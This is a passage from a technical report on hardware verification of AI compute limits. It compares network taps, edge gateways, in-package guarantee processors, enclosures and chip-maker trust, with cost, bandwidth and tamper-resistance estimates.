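Training methods that exchange gradients less often would weaken the cap, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training as one of the main difficulties of verification. They think operators could apply the cap with minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access to check it.

### The scale-up switch

A switch chip has to convert incoming signals into bits to forward them, whether they arrive over copper or fibre. Co-packaged optics can prevent outside devices from tapping the link, but the data is still in electrical form inside the switch. The switch is therefore the only position outside the accelerator's package from which a security processor could observe the whole scale-up network, however link technology changes.

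However, only the switch's designer can use this position. For NVLink that means NVIDIA, whereas UALink members could build their own monitoring switch. Either way, the verifier has to trust a complex chip from a commercial supplier.

Covering a rack's traffic also takes many monitors. Each of the rack's 18 NVLink switch chips connects to 72 accelerators at 100 GB/s each, so it handles 7.2 TB/s. A monitor in one chip would see an eighteenth of every accelerator's traffic. That is enough to show which accelerators are working together, but reconstructing a whole message may require monitors in all 18 chips.

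End-to-end encryption hides the contents of traffic from the switch unless the switch does arithmetic on them. Accelerators training a model often need the sum of all their gradients. In one common method, they pass partial sums around a ring, and each of 72 accelerators sends 2 × 71/72, or 1.97, times the size of its own data. If the switch does the adding instead, each accelerator sends its data once and receives the total once, which cuts the traffic almost in half.

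With ordinary encryption, the switch must have the keys to do this:

1. Each accelerator encrypts its gradients with a key that it shares with the switch.
2. The switch decrypts them and adds them up.
3. The switch encrypts the total and sends it to every accelerator.

To sum gradients from several accelerators, the switch decrypts them, adds them and encrypts the total. A monitor inside the switch could copy each accelerator's readable gradients as well as the total, while a tap on a link into an accelerator would capture only the total. The operator can avoid this exposure by turning off summing in the switch, which nearly doubles the traffic for these operations. An agreement that relied on reading gradients in the switch would therefore have to require that summing stay on.

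Gating needs less access to message contents. A switch could refuse to connect certain accelerators, for example by dividing a domain of 72 accelerators into nine groups of eight. That would hinder large training jobs without anyone decrypting a message, although the network cards could still connect the groups to each other unless their bandwidth were capped too.

### The fibres between racks

When a job spans many racks, its gradients cross fibres that an outsider can reach. A splitter on every link keeps the operator from routing traffic around the taps. Cankaya estimates that copying and randomly sampling the light would account for about 0.2 to 1.5% of the data centre's total cost, depending on how far into the network the taps extend.

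The low figure is for taps on links between his 256-accelerator units. He prices each unit at about $12 million, based on xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which cost about $9.3 billion for 200,000 GPUs, including the building. The network leaving a unit can carry 204.8 Tb/s, counting both directions, and he proposes to sample 0.01% of it, or about 20 Gb/s. An optical switch to select among 256 fibres costs $10,000 to $15,000. One FPGA (a chip whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture) handles the sampled data for about $5,000. With the other parts, the total is around $25,000, or 0.2% of the unit's price.

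Taps further in cost more because many short links use multimode fibre, which leaves too little spare light for a splitter. Replacing the optics costs about 1% of the data centre's total cost, or 0.1% if the buyer orders suitable ones from the start. These estimates cover only materials, not the physical security needed to stop an operator from bypassing the taps, and they exclude copper links.

Even a 0.01% sample can be useful, because the operator can't predict which data the recorder will catch. A block of gradients depends on the model's weights and on all the training examples in that batch, so it is effectively unique. A verifier can rerun that part of the declared job and check whether the numbers match. Cankaya would have the operator label each transfer with its job, layer and training step, so that the verifier doesn't have to search an enormous calculation for the matching block.

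Storage traffic is lighter and comes in bursts. Taps there could fingerprint all of it and show which models and datasets the accelerators load. They would reveal an undeclared model as it loads, but not undeclared use of a declared model. Cankaya puts the taps at 0.3 to 0.5% of total cost in his main text and 0.6 to 0.75% in an appendix. The difference is roughly the $40,000 per unit that he allows for new optics where the existing ones don't suit a splitter.

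Equipping the whole world would strain the supply of optical switches. Cankaya estimates that it would take about 390,600, or one for every 256 accelerators in a stock equal to 100 million H100s, which he expects by 2027. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and he cites a forecast of a little over 50,000 for 2029. He therefore proposes starting at the edge, adding storage taps over the following months or year, and tapping the compute network over several years.

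### The data-centre edge

The edge is much easier to monitor because text uses so little bandwidth. Cankaya estimates from the published performance of the Chinese company DeepSeek's servers that one 256-accelerator unit generates 385,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. Each token leaves with about 250 bytes of packaging, which gives the 0.77 Gb/s mentioned above. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs has just under 800 such units and would send about 600 Gb/s.

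He then assumes 100 times as much traffic, to allow for everything else that crosses the edge. Handling 60 Tb/s takes about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical modules at $450 each. The total of $885,000, which again covers only materials, is just under 0.01% of what Colossus 1 cost. The traffic estimate is based on a model of typical traffic, not on measurements, and a site that sends large amounts of video or copies training data between buildings could exceed it. Even ten times the cost would be only about 0.1% of what Colossus 1 cost.

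The edge is also the easiest place for gating. Users already wait 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token, so an in-line device there can add delay that would be intolerable between accelerators. Gating at the edge also doesn't require cooperation from NVIDIA or other chip makers.

### A gateway that fingerprints all traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, turn the edge position into a detailed design. Their gateway sits just behind the point where the data centre decrypts traffic from outside, and it computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Anyone who has the data can compute the same fingerprint, but nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the data. Outgoing traffic goes through these steps:

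1. The gateway overwrites parts of each message's header that the sender could choose freely, such as port numbers, because they could hide a signal. The new values come from random numbers that both parties generate together.
2. It holds the messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a signal either.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter on that fibre lets the operator check that nothing else goes out.

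The operator keeps the original data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the calculations. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this is about 96%, however large the data centre is. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives worth about €22.5 million.

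Nobody has tested the gateway in hardware or at full scale. A software simulation ran at about 39 Mb/s, while a typical link at the edge runs at 100 Gb/s, roughly 2,600 times as fast. Other researchers have built devices that clean up headers at 100 Gb/s, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

A leak through the model's own answers looks more serious. Rerunning a model doesn't always reproduce its output, because tiny rounding differences can change a word. A verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and a dishonest operator can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 busy GPUs, that is 40 Mb/s, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. Software that makes the output exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leak, and they cite recent work that suggests it is practical.

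The gateway also records evidence without preventing any computation. An operator could train a forbidden model inside the building, and the gateway would only make it harder to get the model or its results out. But a few pages of text describing a discovery would fit through a 40 Mb/s leak in a fraction of a second. The design assumes that data has no other route out of the site, so it needs guards, cameras and checks for hidden transmitters.

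### What larger scale-up domains hide

The network card and the edge see only what leaves a scale-up domain, and domains are growing. Cankaya puts the memory of a 72-GPU Rubin rack at about 21 TB, which is consistent with 288 GB per GPU (72 × 288 GB = 20.7 TB). The table assumes the same 288 GB per GPU for the larger systems NVIDIA has announced. Their GPUs will probably have more memory, so the table's figures for them are more likely too low than too high.

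The table also shows the largest model that would fit. Running a model is assumed to take one byte per parameter, with half the memory left free for working data. Training is assumed to take 16 bytes per parameter, a common figure for the weights, gradients and other values that training keeps. Training also needs room for intermediate results, so the last column is an upper limit.

| System | Racks | Total memory | Largest model it could run | Largest model it could train |
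|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | 1 | 20.7 TB | 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 trillion |
| NVL576 | 8 | 166 TB | 83 trillion | 10 trillion |
| NVL1152 | 8 | 332 TB | 166 trillion | 21 trillion |

A single rack can therefore already run a model with trillions of parameters without the model's internal traffic leaving the domain. A tap on the network card would capture the weights arriving once, then incoming prompts and outgoing answers.

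A domain with enough memory to hold a model may still take too long to train it. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3. To match them, each GPU in an NVL72 would have to be 228 times as fast as an H100, which is far beyond Rubin. In an NVL1152, each would have to be only 14 times as fast, which is plausible for GPUs due in 2028. A training run that needed a large cluster in 2024 could then stay inside one domain, leaving no gradients for the outer taps to sample.

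The same problem weakens the bandwidth cap. Scher and Thiergart's example group has 128 chips, and an NVL1152 has nine times as many. A narrow outside link would no longer stop the NVL1152's chips from training together, so the cap would have to apply inside the domain, at the switch.

Google has gone further, with pods that can connect more than 9,000 accelerators without using the scale-out network. Cankaya notes that a whole frontier training run could finish inside one pod without its traffic crossing a tap on that network.

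Cankaya expects NVL576 to be especially hard to monitor because he treats it as a single copper rack. But NVIDIA plans to spread it across eight racks with optical links between them, which would make monitoring easier. Each accelerator would have 504 of its 575 peers in other racks, so if it exchanged equal amounts of data with all of them, about 88% of its traffic would cross between racks, much of it presumably on fibre. Programmers keep the heaviest traffic within a rack because those links are faster, and an operator who wanted to hide a job could go further and fit all of it into one rack. But a job that needs all 576 accelerators has to use the links between racks, so taps on the scale-up fibres could recover some of the traffic that no longer passes through the network card.

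### Moving the enclosure outward

A supporter of external devices can reply that the secure enclosure should expand to a tray or rack. The closed links would then be inside it, and ordinary network equipment at its edge would intercept the traffic going in and out.

Repairs are the main cost. Cankaya and colleagues use the Llama 3 data to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. If newer hardware fails at the same rate, an enclosure would contain a failure about this often:

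| Enclosure | Accelerators exposed by one breach | Average time between failures inside |
|---|---|---|
| One package | 1 | 5.7 years |
| Tray | 4 | 17 months |
| Rack of 72 | 72 | 29 days |
| Rack of 144 | 144 | 14 days |
| All eight racks of an NVL1152 | 1,152 | 43 hours |

Some failures need only a restart, so technicians wouldn't have to open the enclosure each time. Operators could also leave broken parts in place and rely on spares. This might work for a tray, which would have about two failures in three years. A rack of 72 would have about 38, so it would need far more spares than anyone is likely to pay for.

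The alternative is to let inspectors watch each repair and reseal the enclosure. A site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 48 failures a day regardless of enclosure size, but larger enclosures would expose more hardware during each repair.

Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that suits both air and liquid cooling and traps little heat. A barrier around a single chip lies in the path of the heat, so even a thin layer affects cooling. A barrier around a rack can leave the chips' own cooling unchanged, but it needs openings for coolant pipes, power and network cables, and an attacker could insert a probe through any of them. A coolant leak would be another reason to open the barrier.

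Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. A rack-sized barrier may well fit within the higher limits, but suitable hardware still has to be developed. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof enclosures for servers as an open research problem, and a rack is larger than a server and needs repairs more often.

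Even a rack-sized enclosure wouldn't contain the whole scale-up network of an NVL576 or NVL1152, because NVLink fibres run between the racks. The verifier would need either devices on those fibres or one enclosure around all eight racks. An enclosure that large is effectively a locked room, which depends more on guards and cameras than on a seal. The edge gateway already relies on the same kind of protection for the entire building.

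## Where inside the package could a guarantee processor sit?

A secure enclosure around a single package would rarely need opening, and a breach would expose only one accelerator. But the guarantee processor would have to be inside the package, because an attacker could tamper with anything outside it. Only the companies that design the package or supply its parts can put the processor there. They could place it in its own chiplet, in the chiplet that holds the external links, beside the optical engine, at the base of the memory, or on the compute die.

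### On the only path, or merely in the package

Being in the same package doesn't give a chiplet access to the accelerator's data, because a die-to-die link carries data only between the two dies it connects. *AuthenTree* (2025) describes security hardware that works without such access. Several chiplets jointly check whether the others in the package are genuine, which takes less than a microsecond and adds as little as 0.48% to the silicon area. This check doesn't show what the genuine chiplets compute.

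The same gap affects most designs for a root of trust, the component that the security of everything else depends on. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) explains that most proposals for multi-chiplet packages put the root of trust in a separate chiplet. That chiplet receives only what the package's internal network delivers to it, so a malicious chiplet can do things that the root of trust cannot observe.

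A chiplet off the data path could still control the accelerator. If the guarantee processor served as UCIe 3.0's director chiplet, which supplies the other chiplets with their first updatable code, it could keep an accelerator without a valid licence from starting. It could also use the shared emergency pins to shut the accelerator off later. Both uses are inferences. The processor would depend on other parts for evidence of when to shut the accelerator off.

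But not all of the guarantee processor has to be on the path. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the data through a buffer, a small memory that holds it briefly, and letting the guarantee processor read the buffer. Then only the buffer and the gate have to keep up with the link. In their simplest version, other circuits handle encryption.

The table compares the positions. Its entries are inferences from how the parts connect.

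| Position | What it can read | What can go around it | Can it gate? | Who must change a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiplet in line between the compute die and the NVLink chiplet | All scale-up messages, unless the compute die encrypts them | Host and CPU links, unless the designer routes them through it | Yes | The package designer, with NVIDIA's protocol |
| Block in the NVLink or input/output chiplet | The same | Links that leave the package elsewhere | Yes | The chiplet's maker |
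| Logic beside the optical engine | The bits on that engine's fibres, perhaps only fragments of messages | Other engines and all electrical links | The whole link easily, single messages with difficulty | The optical supplier |
| Logic in the HBM base die | Reads and writes to one memory stack | Data in the compute die's own memory or the CPU's | Yes, by memory address | The memory maker and the accelerator designer |
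| New block at the edge of the compute die | Everything that crosses the edge, before encryption | Nothing, if it covers every link | Yes | The accelerator designer |
| Security processor already on the compute die | Settings and samples of memory | Ordinary data traffic | It can stop the chip but not single messages | The accelerator designer, through new firmware |

### A separate chiplet in line

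In a custom accelerator that uses NVLink Fusion, an in-line guarantee chiplet would sit between the compute die and NVIDIA's chiplet, splitting their UCIe link in two. The compute die would send each outgoing message to the guarantee chiplet, which would check it and pass it to NVIDIA's chiplet. No wires would directly connect the compute die to NVIDIA's chiplet, so the message would have no other route to the NVLink ports.

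NVIDIA's slides show the memory and the accelerator's other links attached to the compute die separately. A guarantee chiplet on the NVLink route would therefore miss code and data that arrive from the CPU or the network card. To cover those too, the designer would have to run the host and CPU links through the same chiplet.

The guarantee chiplet has to receive all the traffic and send it out again, so it needs die edge for two links. At the top speed that Das Sharma lists for an advanced package, each millimeter of die edge carries 2,634 GB/s. The 3 TB/s of Rubin-generation NVLink therefore needs 3,000 ÷ 2,634 = 1.14 mm on the side facing the compute die and the same on the side facing NVIDIA's chiplet, for a total of 2.3 mm.

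| Traffic through the chiplet | Advanced package, 64 Gb/s per lane | Advanced package, 32 Gb/s per lane | Standard package, 64 Gb/s per lane | Standard package, 32 Gb/s per lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, current generation: 3 TB/s | 2.3 mm | 4.6 mm | 16 mm | 27 mm |
| NVLink plus the CPU and host links: about 4.2 TB/s | 3.2 mm | 6.3 mm | 22 mm | 37 mm |
| NVLink, next generation as planned in 2025: 5.4 TB/s | 4.1 mm | 8.2 mm | 29 mm | 48 mm |

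The table gives the total edge for both sides. The middle row assumes that each GPU uses half of the 1.8 TB/s CPU link it shares with another GPU.

These results assume that the consortium's bandwidth figures count both directions, and an independent design supports that assumption. *A 0.29 pJ/b 5.27 Tb/s/mm UCIe Advanced Package Link* describes a link made on a 3-nanometre process, with 64 lanes each way. Its bandwidth is 5.27 Tb/s (659 GB/s) per millimetre of edge, almost exactly half the 1,317 GB/s that the consortium gives for 32 Gb/s lanes. The simplest explanation is that the designers counted one direction and the consortium counted both. If the consortium also counted only one direction, the guarantee chiplet would need half as much edge.

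The columns for 64 Gb/s are less certain, because links that fast are new. Converge Digest's *Alphawave Semi Tapes Out 64 Gbps UCIe Gen3 on TSMC 3nm* reports that one company has sent such a design to the factory, but that doesn't yet show that the design works as intended. But even at 32 Gb/s, a 5 mm square chiplet in an advanced package has enough edge on two opposite sides for every row of the table. In a standard package, it would have to be several times as long, mostly to make room for its connections.

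The compute die needs no extra edge for NVLink, because its link to the guarantee chiplet replaces the one to NVIDIA's chiplet. Links out of the package are a tighter constraint. *RailX* (2025) gives them 128 GB/s per millimetre of edge even with co-packaged optics, about a tenth of its figure for UCIe. Placing the guarantee chiplet may be harder than finding edge for it. UCIe links in an advanced package reach at most 2 mm, so the chiplet would have to sit directly between the compute die and NVIDIA's chiplet, and the interposer would have to be larger to fit it.

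The extra link uses little power. Das Sharma's target is 0.5 picojoules per bit at the highest speeds, which comes to 12 watts for 3 TB/s. At 32 Gb/s per lane the target is 0.3 picojoules per bit, which comes to about 7 watts, and the 3-nanometre design's figure is 0.29 picojoules. Petrie and Aarne put the heat from a Blackwell-generation B200 at up to 1,200 watts, so the link would add about 1% or less to that. An external gate on an optical link would use at least eight times as much energy per bit, even if its optics met the stricter industry target of 4 picojoules.

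### What encryption would add

A guarantee chiplet that encrypts the data it forwards needs much more than wires. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated the computation required for the H100. They assumed AES-GCM encryption with a 256-bit key, which puts each byte through 14 rounds of about four operations each. They rounded the resulting 56 operations to 50 and added half as many for authentication, for a total of 75 per byte. An H100 can perform 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

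- NVLink: 900 billion bytes per second × 75 = 67.5 trillion operations, or 3.4% of the H100's capacity.
- HBM: 3,000 billion bytes per second × 75 = 225 trillion operations, or 11.4%.

Without the rounding, the shares would be 3.8% and 12.7%.

Rubin's NVLink carries as much traffic as the H100's memory did, so encrypting it would also take about 11% of an H100. If that share applied to silicon area, the encryption would fill about 90 mm² of an 800 mm² die, several times the area of a 5 mm × 5 mm chiplet. Dedicated encryption circuits are much more efficient, so 90 mm² is a rough guide to the order of magnitude rather than a forecast. The link circuits themselves would take only about 4 mm² at UCIe's highest published bandwidth per unit area.

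Delay is less of a problem because AES-GCM scrambles data with a stream of bits that doesn't depend on the message. The chiplet can prepare these bits before the data arrives and then combine the two in one quick step. If the chiplet still can't keep up, Petrie and Aarne suggest checking the authenticity of only a pseudo-random part of the traffic. This takes far less computation, but it doesn't keep the rest of the traffic secret.

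### An interposer that checks the traffic

The guarantee logic could also go in the interposer, the layer underneath the dies. An ordinary silicon interposer contains only wiring, but an active interposer also has transistors. Messages between the dies already pass through it, so logic there could check them without an extra chiplet.

*2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system, designed for buyers who don't trust their chiplets. ("2.5D" means mounting dies side by side on an interposer.) The system has 64 small Arm cores in four chiplets, plus four chiplets of shared memory. The interposer contains the connections between them and a monitor in front of each memory. When a core requests a read or write, the monitor checks the request against a list of rules. Each rule specifies a core, a range of addresses and what the core may do there. If no rule allows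 the request, the monitor drops it, returns an error and alerts a trusted processor in the interposer. The interposer also labels each request with the sender's identity, so one chiplet can't pose as another.

In one simulated test, the cores shared a calculation and one tried to overwrite another's result. The monitor blocked the write before it reached the memory. Nabeel and colleagues simulated the circuits and drew up a full physical layout, but they didn't manufacture the system. Adding the security features to the layout increased the delay on the slowest signal path by 1.13% and power use by 12.95%. The interposer didn't need to be larger, because the chiplets on top determine its size.

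They also considered putting the checks in a security chiplet on an ordinary interposer, but rejected it because that one chiplet would be a bottleneck for all communication. This objection is weaker for an accelerator, because its scale-up traffic already passes through one or two chiplets on the way out, and the edge calculation suggests that another could keep up with the traffic.

Williams and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, review a later version with 64 larger cores. It slows standard single-core benchmark programs by about 4% on average. Programs that often fetch data from beyond the core's own cache slow down more, so AI workloads may too. The active interposer has some commercial appeal, though. Moving the internal network and voltage regulators into it cut the total silicon area by 18.5%, and the secured design used 3.2% less power than an unsecured one on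 an ordinary interposer.

Both designs differ greatly from an AI accelerator. The 2020 system uses 0.3 watts in total and runs at about 100 MHz. At one 32-bit word per clock cycle, each of its memories would deliver 0.4 GB/s, while each HBM stack in a Rubin GPU delivers 2,400 GB/s. Nabeel and colleagues recommend making the interposer on an old 65 or 90 nanometre process because it is easier to find a trusted factory that can do so. Logic made on such an old process may be too slow to check HBM traffic. They also assume that whoever runs the finished system won't attack it physically, whereas a guarantee processor may have to withstand physical attacks by the accelerator's owner.

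### A block in the chiplet that holds the outward links

If the guarantee block sat inside NVIDIA's NVLink chiplet, an outgoing message would cross the UCIe link from the compute die, pass through the protocol converter, and stop in a buffer that the block controls. If the block approved the message, it would continue to the NVLink ports and leave the package. This placement needs neither a second die-to-die link nor a larger interposer.

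The block could also examine each message before the chiplet spreads the traffic over 18 connections. This would be a large advantage over an external tap, which would have to collect the pieces from different cables or fibres. The block is also a natural place for encryption, provided the compute die hasn't already encrypted the data with keys that the block lacks.

The block's coverage depends on which links run through its chiplet. If valley.town is right that two chiplets hold all of Rubin's outward links, a block in each could cover the whole GPU, as long as the two blocks shared their records. In a custom accelerator, the NVLink chiplet carries only NVLink, so the PCIe and CPU links would need their own blocks.

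Only NVIDIA could add the block to an NVLink chiplet, whereas any UALink member could add it to a UALink chiplet. But NVIDIA's chiplet goes into other companies' accelerators, so a single design change could put the block in several makers' products.

### Logic beside the optical engine

An optical engine's driver and amplifier circuits typically sit on an electronic chip, which is joined to a photonic chip that handles the light. An outgoing message would travel from the compute die, perhaps through an input/output chiplet, to the electronic chip. The electronic chip would then control the modulators that encode the message in light, which leaves on a fibre. Guarantee logic in the electronic chip would sit at the last point where the data is still electrical.

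*VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) finds that stacking the two chips gives the most bandwidth per unit area, and that designers can choose from many manufacturing processes for the electronic chip. Presumably they could pick one dense enough to add some guarantee logic.

By this stage, however, the link may have divided each message among several lanes and engines. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) assumes a 15 by 25 mm engine that carries 12.8 Tb/s in each direction. One such engine could carry all 12 Tb/s that a Rubin GPU sends over NVLink, so the guarantee logic might have every piece of a message in one place. With smaller engines, it would have only fragments. For example, each of the eight engines in the package that Ayar Labs and Alchip proposed might carry an eighth of every message.

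The electronic chip can easily cut the link by not driving the modulators. It could also ignore incoming signals, which an inspector who controls only the external laser can't do. Blocking individual messages is harder, because the chip would need enough buffers and protocol logic to recognise a message and handle the request to resend it. This would duplicate much of the NVLink chiplet.

The main advantage of putting the processor in the optics is that some optical suppliers are independent of the accelerator makers and could sell one design to several of them. But this won't be possible until accelerators have optics in their packages, and even then the processor would cover only the optical links.

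### Logic in the HBM base die

Each HBM stack sits on a base die that passes data between the interposer and the memory dies above. When a calculation needs weights, the compute die sends a request across the interposer to the base die, which fetches the data and returns it by the same route. Guarantee logic in the base die would be on the only path to that stack, so it could record or block any read or write.

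Petrie and Aarne consider HBM a promising place for the guarantee logic. The logic could take snapshots of the memory and randomly recheck some of the accelerator's calculations. All leading accelerators need HBM, which is hard to make, so an owner could hardly replace it with memory that lacked the logic. It would also be easier to use the same design across different accelerators than it would be for most other components.

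But it would receive the data with little context. A request contains an address but doesn't show whether the bytes there are weights or gradients, or whether they came from another accelerator. If the compute die spreads its data over all eight of Rubin's stacks, the eight base dies would also have to combine their records to reconstruct that data. Encrypting one stack's 2.4 TB/s at 75 operations per byte would take about 9% of an H100's capacity. All this work would generate heat directly under memory dies that tolerate it poorly.

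Some data never reaches the HBM. A GPU can use the CPU's memory over NVLink-C2C, and a compute die keeps its most immediate results in its own memory. Graphcore, a British chip company, built an accelerator with an unusually large on-die memory of about 900 MB. A frontier model's weights are far too large to fit there, so they would normally pass through HBM, but many intermediate results might not.

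Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that HBM had little or no reprogrammable computing ability, though Samsung and SK Hynix were trying to add some. The industry is also moving towards base dies designed for particular customers. An announcement on TechPowerUp promotes custom base dies that connect to the compute die over UCIe, so that the compute die could use the same stretch of edge for memory and for other chiplets. NVIDIA's roadmap lists custom memory for its Feynman GPUs. Customers who commission their own base dies could also ask for guarantee logic, but neither the announcement nor the roadmap mentions any.

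### A new block on the compute die

A guarantee block could sit on the compute die, where the internal network meets the links that leave the die. A message would go from the processing unit across the internal network to the block, then to the circuits that send it off the die. The block would receive the data before any other part encrypted it for transmission. If the designer put a block in front of every link, no data could enter or leave the die without passing through one.

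Tampering would be hardest here, because the signals between the block and the rest of the accelerator never leave the silicon. Petrie and Aarne also see an advantage in the supply chain. A factory prints all copies of a die from the same masks, so nobody could divert accelerators before they received their guarantee processors.

But each accelerator designer would have to do the work separately, and the block would take up room on the most expensive silicon in the package. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years would also apply, as it would to any new hardware in the package.

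### Security processors that accelerators already have

Accelerators already contain small processors that manage the chip. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each NVIDIA GPU has 10 to 40 cores based on RISC-V, an open processor design. Some of these cores form the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver software on the CPU and reportedly has full access to the GPU, including its memory controllers.

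That access doesn't put the processor on the data path. Weights that arrive over NVLink go straight to memory, and a small management core couldn't handle terabytes per second. The processor could probably read samples of memory, change settings and stop the GPU, but it would need to control faster circuits on the data path to gate the traffic.

Graphcore's GC200 chip, which went to the factory in 2020, is an example of such a division of labour. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the security features that the team built into it. Encryption circuits sit between the PCIe link and the chip's 1,472 cores, so code and data are readable only inside the chip. A separate security processor manages the keys and signs reports of what software is running. The additions take up less than 1% of the chip, and in tests on a development board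 they slowed AI training by less than 5%.

These results are encouraging because they come from real silicon, but the circuits handled only 32 GB/s. Rubin's NVLink is roughly 50 to 100 times as fast, depending on whether the 32 GB/s counts one direction or both. The prototype also didn't encrypt the links between accelerators, and its security processor was on the circuit board instead of the die. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with physical access could exploit either weakness, and they expect a later generation to fix both.

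Graphcore's compiler plans every data transfer on the GC200 in advance, so the program file defines everything the chip will send and receive. This would help a guarantee processor, which could in principle inspect the file before allowing it to run. On a GPU, software on the host directs the work while the program runs, so a similar check would cover much less.

NVIDIA brought confidential computing to widely used AI hardware with the H100. *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) reviews 51 designs for protected computing on accelerators and lists the H100 as having its own hardware root of trust, which lets a remote party check the state of the GPU. Blackwell added NVLink encryption, so frontier accelerators already have a root of trust and encryption on their main external links.

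These features protect the customer's work, but they don't restrict what the customer computes. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are trying to use them to produce evidence for outsiders. In EQTY's approach, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software and data in a training run, so a developer can later show an auditor what ran. The developer can still run something else with the protected mode off. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, NVIDIA's version worked only within a single server, and NVIDIA didn't claim that it resisted sophisticated physical tampering.

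None of these precedents is a guarantee processor on a frontier accelerator. The quickest way to get something similar may be new firmware for the processors that accelerators already have. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would stop the accelerator unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its authorisation, and the renewal could depend on evidence about past use. The firmware could run on hardware that data centres already own, but NVIDIA would have to sign it. The main weakness is the signature check at start-up. An attacker who disturbs the supply voltage at exactly the moment of the check can make some chips accept firmware that the manufacturer never signed.

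## Would parties who distrust the chip maker accept a mechanism inside the package?

A government that wants limits on AI computing may distrust the companies that could put a guarantee processor in the package as much as it distrusts the accelerator's owner. *ZTEE*, an essay from the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots, splits trustworthy hardware into two tasks: securing a finished chip against attackers, and securing it against people in its supply chain. Moving the guarantee processor into the package makes the first task easier and the second harder.

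### Protection from the owner

An owner with ordinary tools could disconnect an external device or feed it false signals. If the guarantee processor is on the compute die, the wires to it are buried in silicon. To change the signals on those wires, an attacker needs techniques such as touching the circuits with microscopic probes, causing errors with a laser, or cutting and adding wires with a focused ion beam. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) lists these techniques.

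A block on the same mask as the compute die is also hard to leave out of some units, which matters because people swap parts between the factory and the customer. The same paper cites a 2012 US Senate investigation that found over 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in military systems, including the mission computers of fighter jets.

Removing the mechanism may also destroy the accelerator. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks on the die, each of which checks the digital signature on a licence. A fresh random number for each check stops the owner from reusing an old licence. An attacker has to defeat every block without damaging the chip. If each attempt on a block works 99.9% of the time and the die has 5,000 blocks, the chance of defeating them all is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. The calculation assumes each block needs its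 own attack, so it wouldn't apply to an attacker who stole the key that signs the licences. The blocks control only whether the chip runs, and can't detect what it is computing.

Physical protection has limits even inside a chip. Attackers got around the PlayStation 3's encryption by inducing faults in its hardware. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone did break an older IBM device, and it is unclear whether the four would withstand an attack by a state. Their makers publish little about how the defences work. A bank can accept that secrecy from a supplier it trusts, but it is a problem for a government that wants to check the device itself.

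### What the maker would have to agree to

Chip makers already build in security processors when they see a reason to. Many Intel CPUs contain the Intel Management Engine, which handles functions such as theft protection and feature licensing. Petrie and Aarne describe its design as closed and obfuscated. To include a guarantee processor, a maker would also have to show part of its design to outsiders and sell a product that can block its customers' workloads.

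Petrie and colleagues expect US export controls and demand for better protection of AI models to push makers in this direction. That demand has already produced confidential computing. But customers who pay to stop a data centre's owner from accessing their model are not asking for a processor that also restricts them, so their demand may fall well short of producing a guarantee processor.

A chip maker willing to put a mechanism inside the package could do so only in its own future products, not in chips it has already sold. Each accelerator design needs separate work, which probably takes years. Petrie and Aarne note that retrofitting may be especially important for countries that can't buy NVIDIA's newest chips. An agreement with such a country would have to cover its older accelerators and any it makes itself, and each domestic maker would also have to cooperate.

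Integration also makes auditing harder. Petrie and Aarne concede that guarantee hardware spread throughout an accelerator would be hard to disable but also hard for outsiders to examine. An off-switch protected by thousands of scattered blocks is therefore a bad model for a processor that rivals are supposed to inspect.

Even a perfect audit of a chip's design doesn't check what the factory makes. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains that most chip designers no longer own advanced factories, so they send a layout file to a foundry and depend on the foundry to make exactly what the file specifies. Someone could insert a hardware Trojan (a hidden malicious change to a chip) in the design, the masks or the manufacturing process.

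### An open block with a fixed boundary

To address the auditing problem, Petrie and Aarne propose keeping the guarantee processor in a dedicated block and publishing that block's design. The maker could keep the rest of the accelerator secret. Reviewers would have a small, simple circuit to study, and several makers could use the same design.

Publishing the block's design would help reviewers find mistakes and deliberate weaknesses in it, but they would also need to know what surrounds it. The closed part of the chip might supply the block's power and clock signal, contain a route around it, or have a debug mode that can change its memory. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* reports that complicated chips need many debug modes to get everything working, and that an adversary may be able to recover secret keys from a chip in the wrong state. The maker would therefore have to disclose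 every connection that crosses the block's boundary and convince reviewers that no others exist.

The guarantee logic could also run on an FPGA, whose regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot. The verifier can also switch between different configurations that do the same job, so a factory can't easily design a Trojan for any one of them. An FPGA generally needs more silicon and runs more slowly than a fixed circuit, so it suits the guarantee processor better than the gate, which has to handle terabytes of data per second.

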